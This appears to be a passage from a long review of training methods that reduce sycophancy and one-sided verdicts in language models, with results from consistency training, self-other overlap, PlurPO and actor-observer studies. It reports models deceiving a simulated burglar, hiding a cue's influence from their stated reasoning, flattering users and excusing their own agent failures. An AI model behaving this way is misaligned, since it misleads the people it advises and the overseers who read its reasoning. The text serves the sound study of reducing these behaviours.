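This loss is about 0.80 at both *p* = 0.82 and *p* = 0.35, and reaches its minimum of 0.67 at *p* = 0.6. Training therefore moves both first-person versions toward 60%, where the ownership gap is zero. If the developers kept only the most likely clean answer, every target would be A and training would move both versions toward 100%. The gap would still close, but a mild preference for A would become near certainty. Chua and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling their targets at random.

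Their own experiment used multiple-choice questions and GPT-3.5 Turbo. In about 10,000 training examples, a user suggested an answer chosen at random, so the suggestion was sometimes correct. The researchers added the same number of ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other abilities. They measured how much more often the model gave a particular wrong answer when the prompt was biased toward it. On new sets of questions, this figure fell from 23% to 3%. It fell to 16% for a control model trained on its own answers to unbiased prompts, so some of the improvement came from extra training of any kind.

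About half of the clean answers included step-by-step reasoning, so the model was trained to reproduce the reasoning as well as the answer. The reasoning matters because a model can build a plausible argument for whatever the user suggested. On one set of exam questions, 27.2% of GPT-3.5's responses were coherent arguments for an answer that a cue had pushed it toward. Training reduced this share to 15.1%. People who compare replies may not notice such arguments, but they can be detected by comparison with the model's answer to the clean prompt.

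### Matching the verdict but not the words

The loss covers every word of the target, so it trains tone as well as the verdict. There is little reason to express sympathy for either person in a reply about two strangers. Using such a reply as the target when A is the user would teach the model to be as detached with A as with an onlooker. Developers could rewrite the targets to be warmer, as Isley and colleagues did with human comments while almost always preserving the verdict. They could also reward only the verdict.

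Rate matching, a method from Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, does the second. The model writes many replies to each version of a prompt, and a classifier marks whether each has some property. In the roommate case, let *T* be 1 if a reply sides with A and 0 if it doesn't. Let *r* be the share of replies to one version that side with A, and *r*₀ the share the developers want. Each reply then earns a reward of

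−(*r* − *r*₀)(*T* − *r*).

When A is the user, *r* is 0.82, and the clean prompt gives an *r*₀ of 0.60. A reply that sides with B earns a reward of 0.18, while one that sides with A earns −0.04. When B is the user, siding with A earns 0.16 and siding with B earns −0.09. The consistency reward does not depend on how kindly the model speaks, so the model can comfort A and still side with B.

Developers can use this method without a clean prompt by making the average across all versions the target. For the two first-person versions, that target would be 58.5%. Averaging would help with stories that nobody can retell neutrally, perhaps because the details reveal who the narrator is.

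Imran and colleagues compared rate matching with bias-augmented training on Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Bias-augmented training was better at reducing the influence of the cue used in training, an argument for a wrong answer. On other cues, the two methods did equally well with Llama, and rate matching did better with gpt-oss-20b. Rate matching needed only 64 training questions, compared with 2,048 for bias-augmented training, but the model had to write 128 replies to each version of each question.

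The methods differed more in how often the models mentioned the cue when it had still changed their answer. After bias-augmented training, both models mentioned it less often in these cases. The clean targets never refer to a cue, so training on them discourages any mention of it. Rate matching mostly didn't change how often the models mentioned the cue, though gpt-oss-20b did mention the trained cue less. In the roommate example, the equivalent failure would be a model that still favors A because A is the one asking, but no longer gives any sign of it.

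### Matching activations

As a model reads a prompt, each layer computes a list of numbers for every token. These numbers are called activations. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduced activation consistency training, which makes a wrapped prompt produce nearly the same activations as the clean one. If *h*(*x′*) is the model's activations on the wrapped prompt and *h*₀(*x*) is the original model's activations on the clean prompt, the loss is

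average of ‖*h*(*x′*) − *h*₀(*x*)‖²

over all layers and the chosen token positions. The values in *h*₀(*x*) stay fixed during training, and no answer enters the loss.

The researchers first tested the idea without any training. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on a clean prompt and saved its activations. Then they ran it on the wrapped prompt, replacing its activations with the saved ones at every layer and every position in the prompt. The model avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the replacement. Replacing activations at only one middle layer raised the rate to 65%, so the user's suggestion evidently influences the answer by several routes.

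After real training, the same model reached only 64%, probably partly because training covered fewer tokens than the overwriting did. Training went badly when the researchers tried to match activations everywhere, so they matched only the identical text at the end of both prompts.

That restriction is awkward for retold stories because changing "I" and "my roommate" to "A" and "B" alters words throughout, and the two prompts may share little more than the final question. A better wrapped prompt would begin with "I am A" or "I am B" and use the letters throughout. Everything after the first sentence would then match the clean prompt. The model could also answer with a letter, so nobody would have to translate "you" and "your roommate".

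Irpan and colleagues trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning turned off, on prompts in which the user preferred a wrong answer. They compared the two kinds of consistency training with supervised fine-tuning on old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and with direct preference optimization, which used the clean answer as the preferred response and the wrapped answer as the rejected one. The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong answer on exam questions.

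| Model | Before training | Old answers | Preference optimization | Activation consistency | Bias-augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.8% | 72.0% | 64.0% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 70.3% | 71.9% | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 64.0% | 66.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 73.0% | 72.5% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 81.4% | 73.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |

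Both consistency methods improved the Gemma models by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. Gemini had less room to improve and gained at most 3 points. Training Gemini on the old answers cut its accuracy on unmodified questions from 90.3% to 66.4%, while bias-augmented training left it at 89.1%. This difference is a good reason to have a model generate its own training targets.

The two consistency methods got similar results in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, bias-augmented training moved the activations for clean and wrapped prompts further apart. Activation training barely lowered the loss that bias-augmented training minimizes. A model can therefore learn to answer two versions of a dispute alike while processing them differently.

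### Training on the model's own replies

In bias-augmented training, the model learns only from replies to clean prompts. None of these replies begins by echoing the user's suggestion, so the model gets no practice at recovering from such a start. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (May 2026) argue that fixed targets also lead models to memorize the surface of the training examples, which makes them generalize poorly, and to lose other abilities.

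In the on-policy version, the model being trained writes a fresh reply to the wrapped prompt at every step. A frozen copy of the original model reads the clean prompt and computes how likely it would have been to write each token of that reply. For token *y*ₜ, the difference is

*δ*ₜ = log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x′*, earlier tokens) − log *p*₀(*y*ₜ | *x*, earlier tokens),

where *p* belongs to the model in training and *p*₀ to the frozen copy. Training lowers the average difference, which is zero only when the two assign the same probabilities.

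When A is the user, the difference at the token that names the winner of the dispute is ln(0.82/0.60), or 0.31, if the model names A, and ln(0.18/0.40), or −0.80, if it names B. The average, weighted by how often the model names each, is about 0.11. Training reduces this average by lowering the probability of A until it reaches 60%. The frozen copy works much like the blinded copy that Christian and Mazor consulted, except that developers can discard it after training.

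This method needs the letter labels even more than the earlier methods do. A frozen copy of the model, given text about two strangers, would assign the word "you" a very low probability, and training would discourage the model from using it. The copy would also assign a low probability to "I can see why you're fed up", so developers who wanted to keep the sympathy would have to score the verdict separately.

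Han and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, NVIDIA's Nemotron-30B and gpt-oss-20b on 14,222 pairs of exam questions, with and without a user promoting a wrong answer. Before this training, the models gave the promoted answer on new questions 15.4% of the time on average. This fell to 11.2% with bias-augmented training and 8.1% with the on-policy version. Some of those answers were mistakes the models would have made anyway. Bias-augmented training removed 36% to 72% of the increase caused by the user, and on-policy training removed 76% to 85%.

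On-policy training's larger benefit was preserving the models' other abilities. Bias-augmented training lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions by 15 to 35 percentage points, while on-policy training kept them within about 7 points of the original scores. On-policy training requires more computation because the model has to keep writing new replies. The test questions used the same format as the training questions, so the lower sycophancy rate is weak evidence that the model would treat both roommates alike.

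### Self-other overlap

Another method trains directly on the difference between self and other. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues took the idea from neuroscience in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024). In a brain region involved in empathy, people who perform extreme acts of altruism show more overlap between the activity representing themselves and the activity representing others. The researchers tried to produce a similar overlap in language models to make them less deceptive.

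They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in who was involved. In one, the model plans to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob plans to steal the object and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. The loss is the mean squared difference between the activations for the two prompts at one chosen layer:

loss = average of (*a*(self) − *a*(other))².

In the test scenario, the model and a burglar named Bob both want an expensive object, and only the model knows where it is. Bob asks where it is, and pointing him to the room with a cheap object counts as deception.

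| Model | Before training | Told to be honest | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The two larger models scored about 0.4 points lower on a test of general ability scored out of 10. The effect mostly held when Bob's name and the wording were changed, but it was less reliable in new situations. In a treasure hunt, the larger models stopped deceiving Bob altogether, but Mistral still deceived him 99.7% of the time. In an escape room, Mistral's deception rate fell from 98.8% to 59.2%.

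Even the starting rate depends on the experimental set-up. The conference abstract of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports a fall from 95.2% to 15.9% for the same Mistral model, while the fuller version gives a starting rate of 73.6%.

Critics object that a useful assistant has to distinguish itself from others. For example, a robot asked for a coffee shouldn't fetch one for itself. Carauleanu and colleagues tested whether their models confused themselves with others, using a scenario in which the model and Bob had seen an object in different places. Two of the models were still right every time when asked where Bob thought the object was, and the third was right 95.2% of the time. But this tested only whether the models could track Bob's beliefs, and a model could know those perfectly while treating his wants as its own, which is the problem in the coffee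 example.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from overlap. The training prompts and the main test both involve recommending a room to a thief, so the models may partly have learned to name the room a thief would want. The treasure hunt counts against this explanation for the larger models. But in Gemma, the measure of overlap used for the other two models stayed at 0.527 after training. The researchers found an increase only when they looked at a different set of layers.

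Even if the method works, it addresses a different problem from the ownership gap. In these prompts, "self" refers to the model, and a model can side with A without confusing A with itself. Adapting the method to the roommates would mean making the activations for "A is the user" and "A is a stranger" more similar, which activation consistency training already does.

### How far the training carries over

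Chua and colleagues trained the model only on prompts containing a user's suggestion, but tested it on eight other biases. The table shows some of them, again measured by how much each bias changed the model's answers.

| Source of bias | Before training | Control | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
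| Wrong answer in the model's own turn | 33% | 32% | 25% |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of two responses being compared | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of all eight | 43% | 38% | 27% |

The average fell by 37%, compared with 12% for the control. Variety in the training data helped, since the average fell by only 20% when the researchers used one phrasing of the user's suggestion instead of 64.

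The third row is the closest to judging one's own answer. The researchers placed a wrong answer in the model's turn and asked it to explain its reasoning. Training on the user's suggestions reduced the effect by only about a quarter. Imran and colleagues trained on a different cue, and their bias-augmented training made gpt-oss-20b *more* likely to go along with an answer planted in its own turn. A model that has learned to disregard suggestions from elsewhere may not have learned to doubt answers that appear to be its own.

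Training did not make the model less sensitive to the order of two responses, or more consistent across ten paraphrases of the same question. Chua and colleagues suggest that order is hard because the prompt contains no biasing text to ignore. If so, third-person retelling could also be difficult, because a story told in the first person shows whose story it is through its pronouns, rather than in a separate sentence the model can disregard, such as "I'm fairly sure the answer is Lyon."

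The position of the cue also matters. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with four methods on the same 1,213 questions. The methods were bias-augmented training, activation consistency, rate matching, and a method related to activation consistency that matches attention, the weight the model gives each part of the prompt. Every training cue came before the question. All four methods reduced the influence of wrong suggestions in that position, but they reduced the influence of correct suggestions by about as much.

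When Gupta and colleagues moved the cue to the end of the prompt, activation and attention matching removed less than a tenth of its influence. Bias-augmented training made Llama follow the cue more than it had originally. Rate matching held up best in Llama. It seemed to hold up in Gemma too, but mainly because Gemma had become biased toward answering D, which it did on 54% of questions without a cue. The position effect remained when the researchers compared cues that the original model had followed about equally often, so it wasn't simply due to later cues being stronger.

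This is a practical problem for the proposal above to begin each wrapped prompt with "I am A". A model trained that way might ignore the first sentence and still take A's side when a user finishes with "I'm A, by the way". Developers would have to vary where the user's identity appears, as Chua and colleagues did with their suggestions. That is harder with activation matching, which can train only on text that comes after the cue.

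Transfer can be much broader when the new cue has the same form. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) studied prompts whose biographical details lead a model to adopt a historical figure's identity. Given enough details about harmful figures, Gemma 2 27B adopted their identities 93% of the time. Bias-augmented training on 200 examples about Hitler reduced the rate to zero for Hitler and for 43 other people not mentioned in training. Training on Gandhi worked just as well. The model had apparently learned not to take on any identity from biographical details. By analogy, training on roommates and siblings might cover neighbors and colleagues if users reveal their side in a similar way.

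### The nearest evidence on ownership

The pairs described here use a third-person retelling as the clean prompt and both parties' first-person versions as the wrapped prompts. No published experiment seems to have trained a model on such pairs and then measured its ownership gap, though several have used part of the design.

*Introspective Coupling* (2026) has material suitable for training models to respond alike across framings. It presents Reddit posts to Qwen3-8B in the first or third person and tests whether the verdict on the narrator changes. But it trains the model to describe its own sycophancy, not to give matching verdicts. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) trains on personal conflicts, but the goal is a reply that everyone affected could accept.

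Training on political prompts comes closer to swapping the two sides. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) rewards a model for treating paired political prompts symmetrically. It combines two rewards so that each blocks the easy shortcut the other allows. A model rewarded only for a balanced tone hedges, refuses or presents both sides instead of answering, while one rewarded only for being equally helpful argues uncritically for whatever stance the prompt requests.

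A model could also take the easy route to consistency in the roommates' dispute by hedging. Pres and colleagues recommend keeping an ordinary training objective alongside the consistency term to rule out such solutions. For disputes, however, that objective may include ratings from users who like to hear that they are right.

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) shows that the effect of training text depends on how it is presented. It trained three small models on the same sentences in different frames, including the model's own replies and the thoughts of a person called Sam. It then tested the models' beliefs about themselves, about Sam, and about Jordan, who did not appear in training. Results for Sam and Jordan were similar. First-person sentences had 6 to 8 points less effect, depending on the model, when they appeared in a record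 of the model's thoughts than when they were its replies. Developers therefore can't assume that training on third-person stories will change how a model responds when someone speaks to it directly.

The most direct evidence on transfer comes from *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), which trained a model using rewards it assigned to its own moral arguments. After training, reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict on 6.6% of ambiguous moral dilemmas, down from 14.3%. Its answers to people seeking advice also became much more direct. Yet when given each party's account of the same conflict, it sided with both narrators almost as often as before (44.0% of the time, compared with 45.3%). It also accepted users' framing of their problems slightly more often (7.5%, up from 5.2%).

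The same experiment also gave the untrained model four examples in the prompt. Randomly chosen examples made its verdicts less dependent on the order of the options, with changes in only 4.3% of dilemmas, but it still sided with both narrators 48.8% of the time. Examples chosen to reduce that rate lowered it to 26.8%. In this model, consistency across option orders was easy to achieve but did not make verdicts more consistent whichever side narrated. Developers who want consistency across narrators should probably include disputes with the narrator swapped in the training data, since training on option order or exam questions may not produce it.

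## Training on disputes, advice and opposing roles

Consistency training usually needs a clean prompt, which developers don't have when only one side of a dispute has been heard. Several groups have instead trained models on disputes and requests for advice. They rewarded replies for resembling those of human commenters, being acceptable to everyone involved, naming the true cause of a failure, or following a company's written principles. A model can improve on most of these measures while its verdict still depends on who is asking.

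### Matching human commenters

Cheng and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO) to try to make Llama 3 8B less sycophantic. DPO trains a model on pairs of replies, making the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one than it is under a frozen copy of the original model.

The prompts were requests for advice, forum posts in which the poster was in the wrong, and short statements that rest on a doubtful assumption, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". For the first two kinds, the preferred reply comforted the poster if a human commenter had, and otherwise didn't. The short statements had no human replies, so the researchers always preferred a reply that questioned the assumption. They trained one model on emotional validation, one on indirectness, one on accepting the user's framing, and one on all three.

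Training changed the model's tone a great deal. On requests for advice, the original model validated users 59 percentage points more often than people did, while the model trained on validation did so 12 points less often than people. Training on indirectness took that behavior from 73 points above the human rate to 4 points below it. Training on framing had almost no effect, moving that behavior from 30 points above the human rate to 32.

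None of these pairs taught the model to give compatible verdicts to two people in the same conflict. When Cheng and colleagues tested the models on conflicts told from both sides, three of the four mostly stopped answering "YTA" or "NTA". The model trained on all three behaviors never cleared both narrators, largely because it gave no usable verdict in 75% of conflicts and condemned both narrators in another 23%. The model trained on indirectness usually answered, and it cleared both narrators in 75% of conflicts, up from 68% before training. Training it to be more direct may have led it to tell more people outright that they were right.

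Missing answers distort comparisons between untrained models too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash each cleared both narrators in only 15% of conflicts, but Claude gave no usable verdict on at least one side in 51% of conflicts, compared with 1% for Gemini. Gemini also condemned both narrators in 27% of conflicts, so its average ownership gap was 0.15 − 0.27 = −0.12, a slight lean against the user.

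In a smaller experiment, Cheng and colleagues trained models on both sides of a case. They took everyday dilemmas with two possible actions and had GPT-4o write a message defending each action, ending with a question such as "Am I being reasonable?" Labels in the dataset showed which values each action served. To train a model toward responsibility, for example, they marked "Yes" as the preferred answer to the user whose action served responsibility and "No" as the preferred answer to the user who wanted to do the opposite. With only 229 to 340 training examples per value, the rate at which models approved both sides fell from 69% to 59% for honesty, 41% for trust, 40% for self-expression and 23% for responsibility.

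A model can't meet these targets by agreeing with everyone, but it could lower the measured rate just by saying "No" more often, whatever the values at stake. A model that chose each answer by coin toss would approve both sides 25% of the time, about the same as the best result here. The method also requires someone to choose the value in advance. In the dispute over the pan, a model trained for tidiness would favor A, and one trained for tolerance would favor B.

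### A veto for everyone involved

*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, from October 2026, starts from the idea that models side with users because they neglect everyone else. Its method, PlurPO, needs no human replies or value labels. A frozen copy of the model produces the training signal in four steps:

1. The copy lists people who might be affected by the user's situation and keeps the three most relevant.
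2. The model in training writes ten candidate replies. Some answer the user's message as written, some take the viewpoint of an affected person, and some answer a third-person rewrite.
3. The copy labels each reply as endorsing the user or pushing back. It then plays each affected person, and the user, and accepts or vetoes the reply on that person's behalf.
4. Replies that everyone accepts become the preferred ones, and replies that anyone vetoes become the rejected ones.

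In one example, a busy researcher asks whether it is all right to have AI write their conference reviews. The people affected include those who submitted the papers and the organizer who oversees the reviews. A reply about the importance of self-care might satisfy the researcher, but the submitters and the organizer would veto it.

The loss adds a term to DPO. Let *u* be the logarithm of how many times likelier the trained model is than the original to write the preferred reply, and let *v* be the same quantity for the rejected reply. For a preferred reply of *n* tokens, the loss is

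ln(1 + *e*^(−β(*u* − *v*))) − (α/*n*) ln *p*(preferred reply),

where β and α are settings the researchers choose. The DPO part depends only on the difference *u* − *v*. It falls even if the preferred reply becomes half as likely, as long as the rejected one becomes, say, a tenth as likely. The added term counteracts this by rewarding the model for making the preferred reply more likely in its own right.

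That term had a large effect on how often the model endorsed what the user had done. The researchers measured this as the share of endorsements among replies that clearly endorsed or criticized the user's actions. After tuning on general advice, Qwen3-8B's share was 80.2% with DPO alone, 57.3% with α = 0.5 and 33.2% with α = 0.8, compared with 52.7% for human commenters.

The table gives the main results, averaged over models from four families.

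| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human endorsement rate on general advice | 17.8 points | 8.0 points |
| Endorses a stated intention to cause harm | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Clears a poster whom forum readers blamed | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| Clears both narrators of the same conflict | 62.9% | 26.6% |

The first row partly reflects tuning, because the researchers chose α and the number of training rounds to match human commenters on a separate set of advice questions. Qwen3-8B's endorsement rate fell from 83% after one round to 70% after two and 45% after three, and they suspect that more rounds would push it too low. They did not tune on the other three tests.

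During the first round, the simulated people vetoed 84% of replies that challenged the user and 85% of replies that endorsed the user, so they weren't just vetoing praise. PlurPO lowered the model's endorsement rate on general advice from 83% to 49%. When the researchers replaced the vetoes with the model's own choice of the better of two replies and kept everything else the same, the rate rose to 89%. Asking the untrained model to consider the people affected lowered it to 68%.

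The researchers also trained a model to prefer replies that took no position. It was neutral in 96% of its replies to people who described harmful plans or conduct. This neutrality often came across as approval, so an adviser who refuses to take sides isn't necessarily impartial. When a user admitted cheating on a girlfriend, the model replied "Your feelings are valid" and didn't mention the cheating. The PlurPO model called the cheating a betrayal of trust.

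As a side effect of PlurPO, the trained model sometimes replied as one of the people in the story and complained of hurt feelings. This happened in 26.7% of replies to harmful intentions, and an extra round of training reduced the rate to 4.9%. The method is also sensitive to the wording of its prompts. With Llama 3.1 8B, the simulated people at first vetoed every reply, leaving nothing to train on, until an AI coding tool reworked the prompts. Using stronger models to simulate the people did not reliably improve the results.

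A more basic problem is that people can reject a fair verdict. If B borrowed A's rent money and refuses to repay it, a realistic simulation of B might veto any reply that says B should, and training would then favor vaguer replies. It is also unclear how far the improvement carries over to other kinds of prompts, because the researchers trained a separate model for each test on prompts like those in the test. For example, the model that less often cleared both narrators of blame was trained on other conflicts from the same collection.

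### The one who acted and the one who watched

Psychologists have long proposed that people blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's on character, a pattern called actor-observer asymmetry. If A skips a turn cleaning the bathroom, A blames a long day at work, while B thinks A is lazy. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern in AI agents.

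GPT-5.1 wrote 200 accounts for the study, each describing a failure with no clear cause, such as a timeout that either a slow server or a bad setting could have caused. In half of them an agent worked for a person, and in the rest one agent planned the work and another carried it out. Each model judged every account twice, once as the agent reviewing its own work and once as an outside auditor. Both times it had to blame either the agent or something external.

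Let *V* be the share of cases in which the model excuses the agent when playing the agent but blames it when playing the auditor, and let *R* be the share with the opposite pattern. In all other cases the two answers match, so

P(blames agent | auditor) − P(blames agent | agent) = *V* − *R*.

This is the ownership gap's counterpart for the model's own role. Random changes of mind should add about equally to *V* and *R*, so they should mostly cancel out in the difference *V* − *R*, which the table shows in percentage points.

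| Model | Agent working for a person | Agent working with another agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 23 − 3 = 20 |
| GPT-5 | 22 − 1 = 21 | 23 − 10 = 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 − 2 = 11 | 31 − 8 = 23 |
| QwQ-32B | 18 − 3 = 15 | 25 − 4 = 21 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 − 4 = 25 | 29 − 3 = 26 |

GPT-5.1's gap of 4 points isn't good evidence of fairness. When a person was involved, it blamed the agent in both roles 94% of the time, which left little room for a difference. With two agents, its gap was 20 points.

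The prompt only assigned these models a role; they had not done the work they were judging. Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model it had written a patch barely changed its rating of the patch. A role in a story may have more influence because it suggests how the character should behave, and because these failures have no correct explanation to constrain the model.

For training, Li and colleagues needed failures whose causes they could check, so they used questions about financial reports and databases. A model answers these in two stages, first retrieving evidence and then reasoning from it. The researchers labelled a failure external to the reasoning stage if the evidence was incomplete, and internal if the evidence was complete but the answer was wrong. A third label covered correct answers.

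GPT-5.1 then wrote two worked examples for each question, one starting from the view of a defensive agent and the other from that of a critical reviewer. Each example begins with the reaction that suits the role, checks it against the evidence, and ends with a conclusion and a next step, such as searching again or revising the answer. A defensive agent might begin by blaming missing documents, find that none were missing, and conclude that the calculation was wrong. The two examples for a question have to reach the same conclusion.

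After fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on these examples, the researchers used reinforcement learning with the reward

*R*₁ + 2*R*₂ + 4*R*₃,

where *R*₁ is for following the format, *R*₂ for identifying the right cause and *R*₃ for answering the original question correctly. No term compares the two roles. The training makes the model more consistent because the right cause is the same whichever role it plays.

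The table compares the original model, the same model prompted to follow the three steps, and the trained model. "Excuses itself" is *V*, the share of cases in which the model blames circumstances only when playing the agent.

| | Finance: right cause | Finance: excuses itself | Databases: right cause | Databases: excuses itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.0% | 22.7% | 35.4% | 22.2% |
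| Three-step prompt | 57.6% | 14.1% | 45.8% | 15.6% |
| Trained | 71.2% | 5.4% | 61.4% | 10.2% |

The trained model still changed its explanation when its role changed in 12.4% of finance cases and 21.9% of database cases, but fewer than half of those changes excused the agent. The bias toward excusing the agent had shrunk more than the inconsistency had.

Li and colleagues told the models to be defensive or critical in these tests, so some of the original asymmetry came from following instructions. Resisting such an instruction is useful when agents review each other's work, but it is different from overcoming a bias that appears unprompted. Correct answers make up 65% of the database test set, so if the accuracy figure covers the whole set, a model that labeled every case "correct" would score higher than the trained one.

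The finance-trained model carried some of the improvement over to the ambiguous failures. With two agents, *V* was 11%, compared with 29% for the original Qwen3-4B. When a person was involved, the trained model blamed the agent less often than the other models did. Li and colleagues interpret this as less favoritism toward the human user. Since those failures have no known cause, the model could also have become too lenient toward the agent.

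This training would be hard to apply to the roommates' quarrel over a pan, because there is no complete file of evidence to check it against. The three-step prompt doesn't need one. A chatbot could state A's view, look for what A's own account leaves open or contradicts, and only then give a verdict.

### Relationship advice in a deployed chatbot

For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic classifier checked these for sycophancy by judging whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept praise in proportion and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

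Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the total, and Claude was sycophantic in 25% of them, so they account for about a third of the sycophantic conversations (3% of the total, out of 9%). Claude often agreed that a partner or friend was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. It also helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they asked it to.

Anthropic singles out pushback as a trigger for sycophancy. Users challenged Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But the extra pushback in relationship conversations would raise their sycophancy rate by only about half a percentage point (6% of conversations times a nine-point increase). Unless pushback has a much stronger effect in relationship conversations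 than elsewhere, most of their excess sycophancy must come from something else, perhaps users' one-sided stories.

Anthropic used the patterns it found to write artificial relationship scenarios for training. In some, the user criticizes Claude's first assessment, and in others the user gives a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well the replies followed the company's constitution.

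Anthropic tested the new models on real conversations, shared by users through the feedback button, in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. Each new model received part of a conversation, with the earlier replies presented as its own, and continued from there. This is a demanding test because a model tends to stay consistent with its previous turns. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance, and it also improved in other areas.

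The new scenarios may account for only part of the improvement. Anthropic says that many things change between model generations and that, without a comparison model, it can't tell how much this training contributed. The test could also have favored Opus 4.7 if some conversations were chosen because Opus 4.6 had given sycophantic replies in them. The grader was another Claude model, though Anthropic staff checked a small number of its judgments by hand.

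Even so, this is evidence about real users, who argue back and leave things out, as people in most laboratory tests do not. Anthropic also sensibly asks Claude not to be overly confident when it has heard only one side. If A says B is "definitely gaslighting" them about the dishes, Claude can take the complaint seriously without confirming that B is gaslighting them.

### Fairness or just more pushback

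The methods differ most in whether anyone checked the verdict from the other side.

| Training | What it rewards | Does the test swap sides? |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on human comments | Being as warm and direct as commenters | Yes, but most models stopped giving verdicts |
| DPO on dilemmas | "Yes" to one side and "No" to the other | Yes |
| PlurPO | Replies that nobody vetoes | Yes, in one of four tests |
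| Actor-observer training | The right cause and the right answer | It swaps the model's role, not the user's |
| Claude's relationship scenarios | Following the constitution | No |

Without a swap, a lower rate of sycophancy could mean that a model is fairer or just that it disagrees more. If a chatbot replaced half of its unfair verdicts for users with unfair verdicts against them, its sycophancy rate would halve, but users' partners would be no better served on average than users.

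Counting only the conflicts in which a model clears both narrators misses part of this problem, because a model can also condemn both. PlurPO led to more verdicts against posters whom forum readers had cleared. On the swapped conflicts, the trained Qwen3-8B condemned both narrators about as often as it cleared both, so its average ownership gap was close to zero even though these verdicts were contradictory.

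Some contradictions are just chance. Suppose a model is perfectly invariant and clears one narrator with probability *p*. It then clears the other with probability 1 − *p*, and clears both with probability *p*(1 − *p*). Two replies to the same prompt agree with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*).

When the PlurPO researchers repeated prompts from the swapped conflicts, the trained Qwen3-8B gave the same verdict 77.5% of the time, compared with the 55% they calculated for random verdicts. With that much randomness, even a model whose verdicts didn't depend on who was narrating would clear both narrators in (1 − 0.775)/2, or about 11%, of conflicts. The reported average is 26.6%, so favoritism or missing information probably explains much of the difference.

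A fair comparison of these methods would report how often each model clears both sides, blames both, gives no verdict, and changes its verdict when asked the same question again. Anthropic can't easily make this comparison with real conversations, because the user's partner never gave an account. But it writes its own training scenarios, so it could also write the partner's version of each one.

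## Consistent errors and cases where ownership matters

Framing invariance is a convenient training goal because developers can check it without knowing who is right. For the same reason, a model can pass the check while giving both roommates the same bad verdict. Invariance is also sometimes the wrong goal, because the right answer depends on whose problem it is.

### When matching makes answers worse

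Consistency training usually moves a model's answers to wrapped prompts toward its answers to clean ones. Suppose a strong model gets 70% of clean questions right, but only 40% when the user suggests an answer. Once training has made the wrapped answers match the clean ones, it gets 70% right on both. If a weak model gets 30% of clean questions right and 60% of wrapped ones, the same training lowers its wrapped accuracy to 30%. Both models end with no gap, so they would score the same on a test of consistency alone.

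The weak model may look contrived, but a single habit can produce both sets of figures. Imagine a model that adopts the user's suggestion half the time, at random, and otherwise answers as it would have anyway. If the model alone is right with probability *a* and its users are right with probability *q*, its accuracy on wrapped prompts is

(*a* + *q*)/2.

We would see the strong model's 40% if its users were right only 10% of the time, and the weak model's 60% if its users were right 90% of the time. Matching the clean answers helps when the model knows more than its users and hurts when it knows less. Most experiments on consistency training supply wrong suggestions, so they resemble the strong model's case. A chatbot that answers mechanics' questions about machines they service every day may be closer to the weak model's case.

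Training introduces some errors even in the strong model. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to its users' mistakes, training turns 31.5% of its wrapped answers from wrong to right, but turns 1.5% from right to wrong because the model discards the users' good suggestions along with the bad ones.

The ordinary objective that Pres and colleagues recommend keeping alongside consistency can help. In one version of their proposal, training maximizes

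*L* + *λC*,

where *L* rewards answers that are good in their own right, *C* is 0 when two answers are consistent and −1 when they aren't, and *λ* sets how much consistency counts. With *L* in place, a consistently wrong answer still scores badly. But *L* needs some independent source of good answers, which is easy to find for arithmetic and hard to find for dirty dishes.

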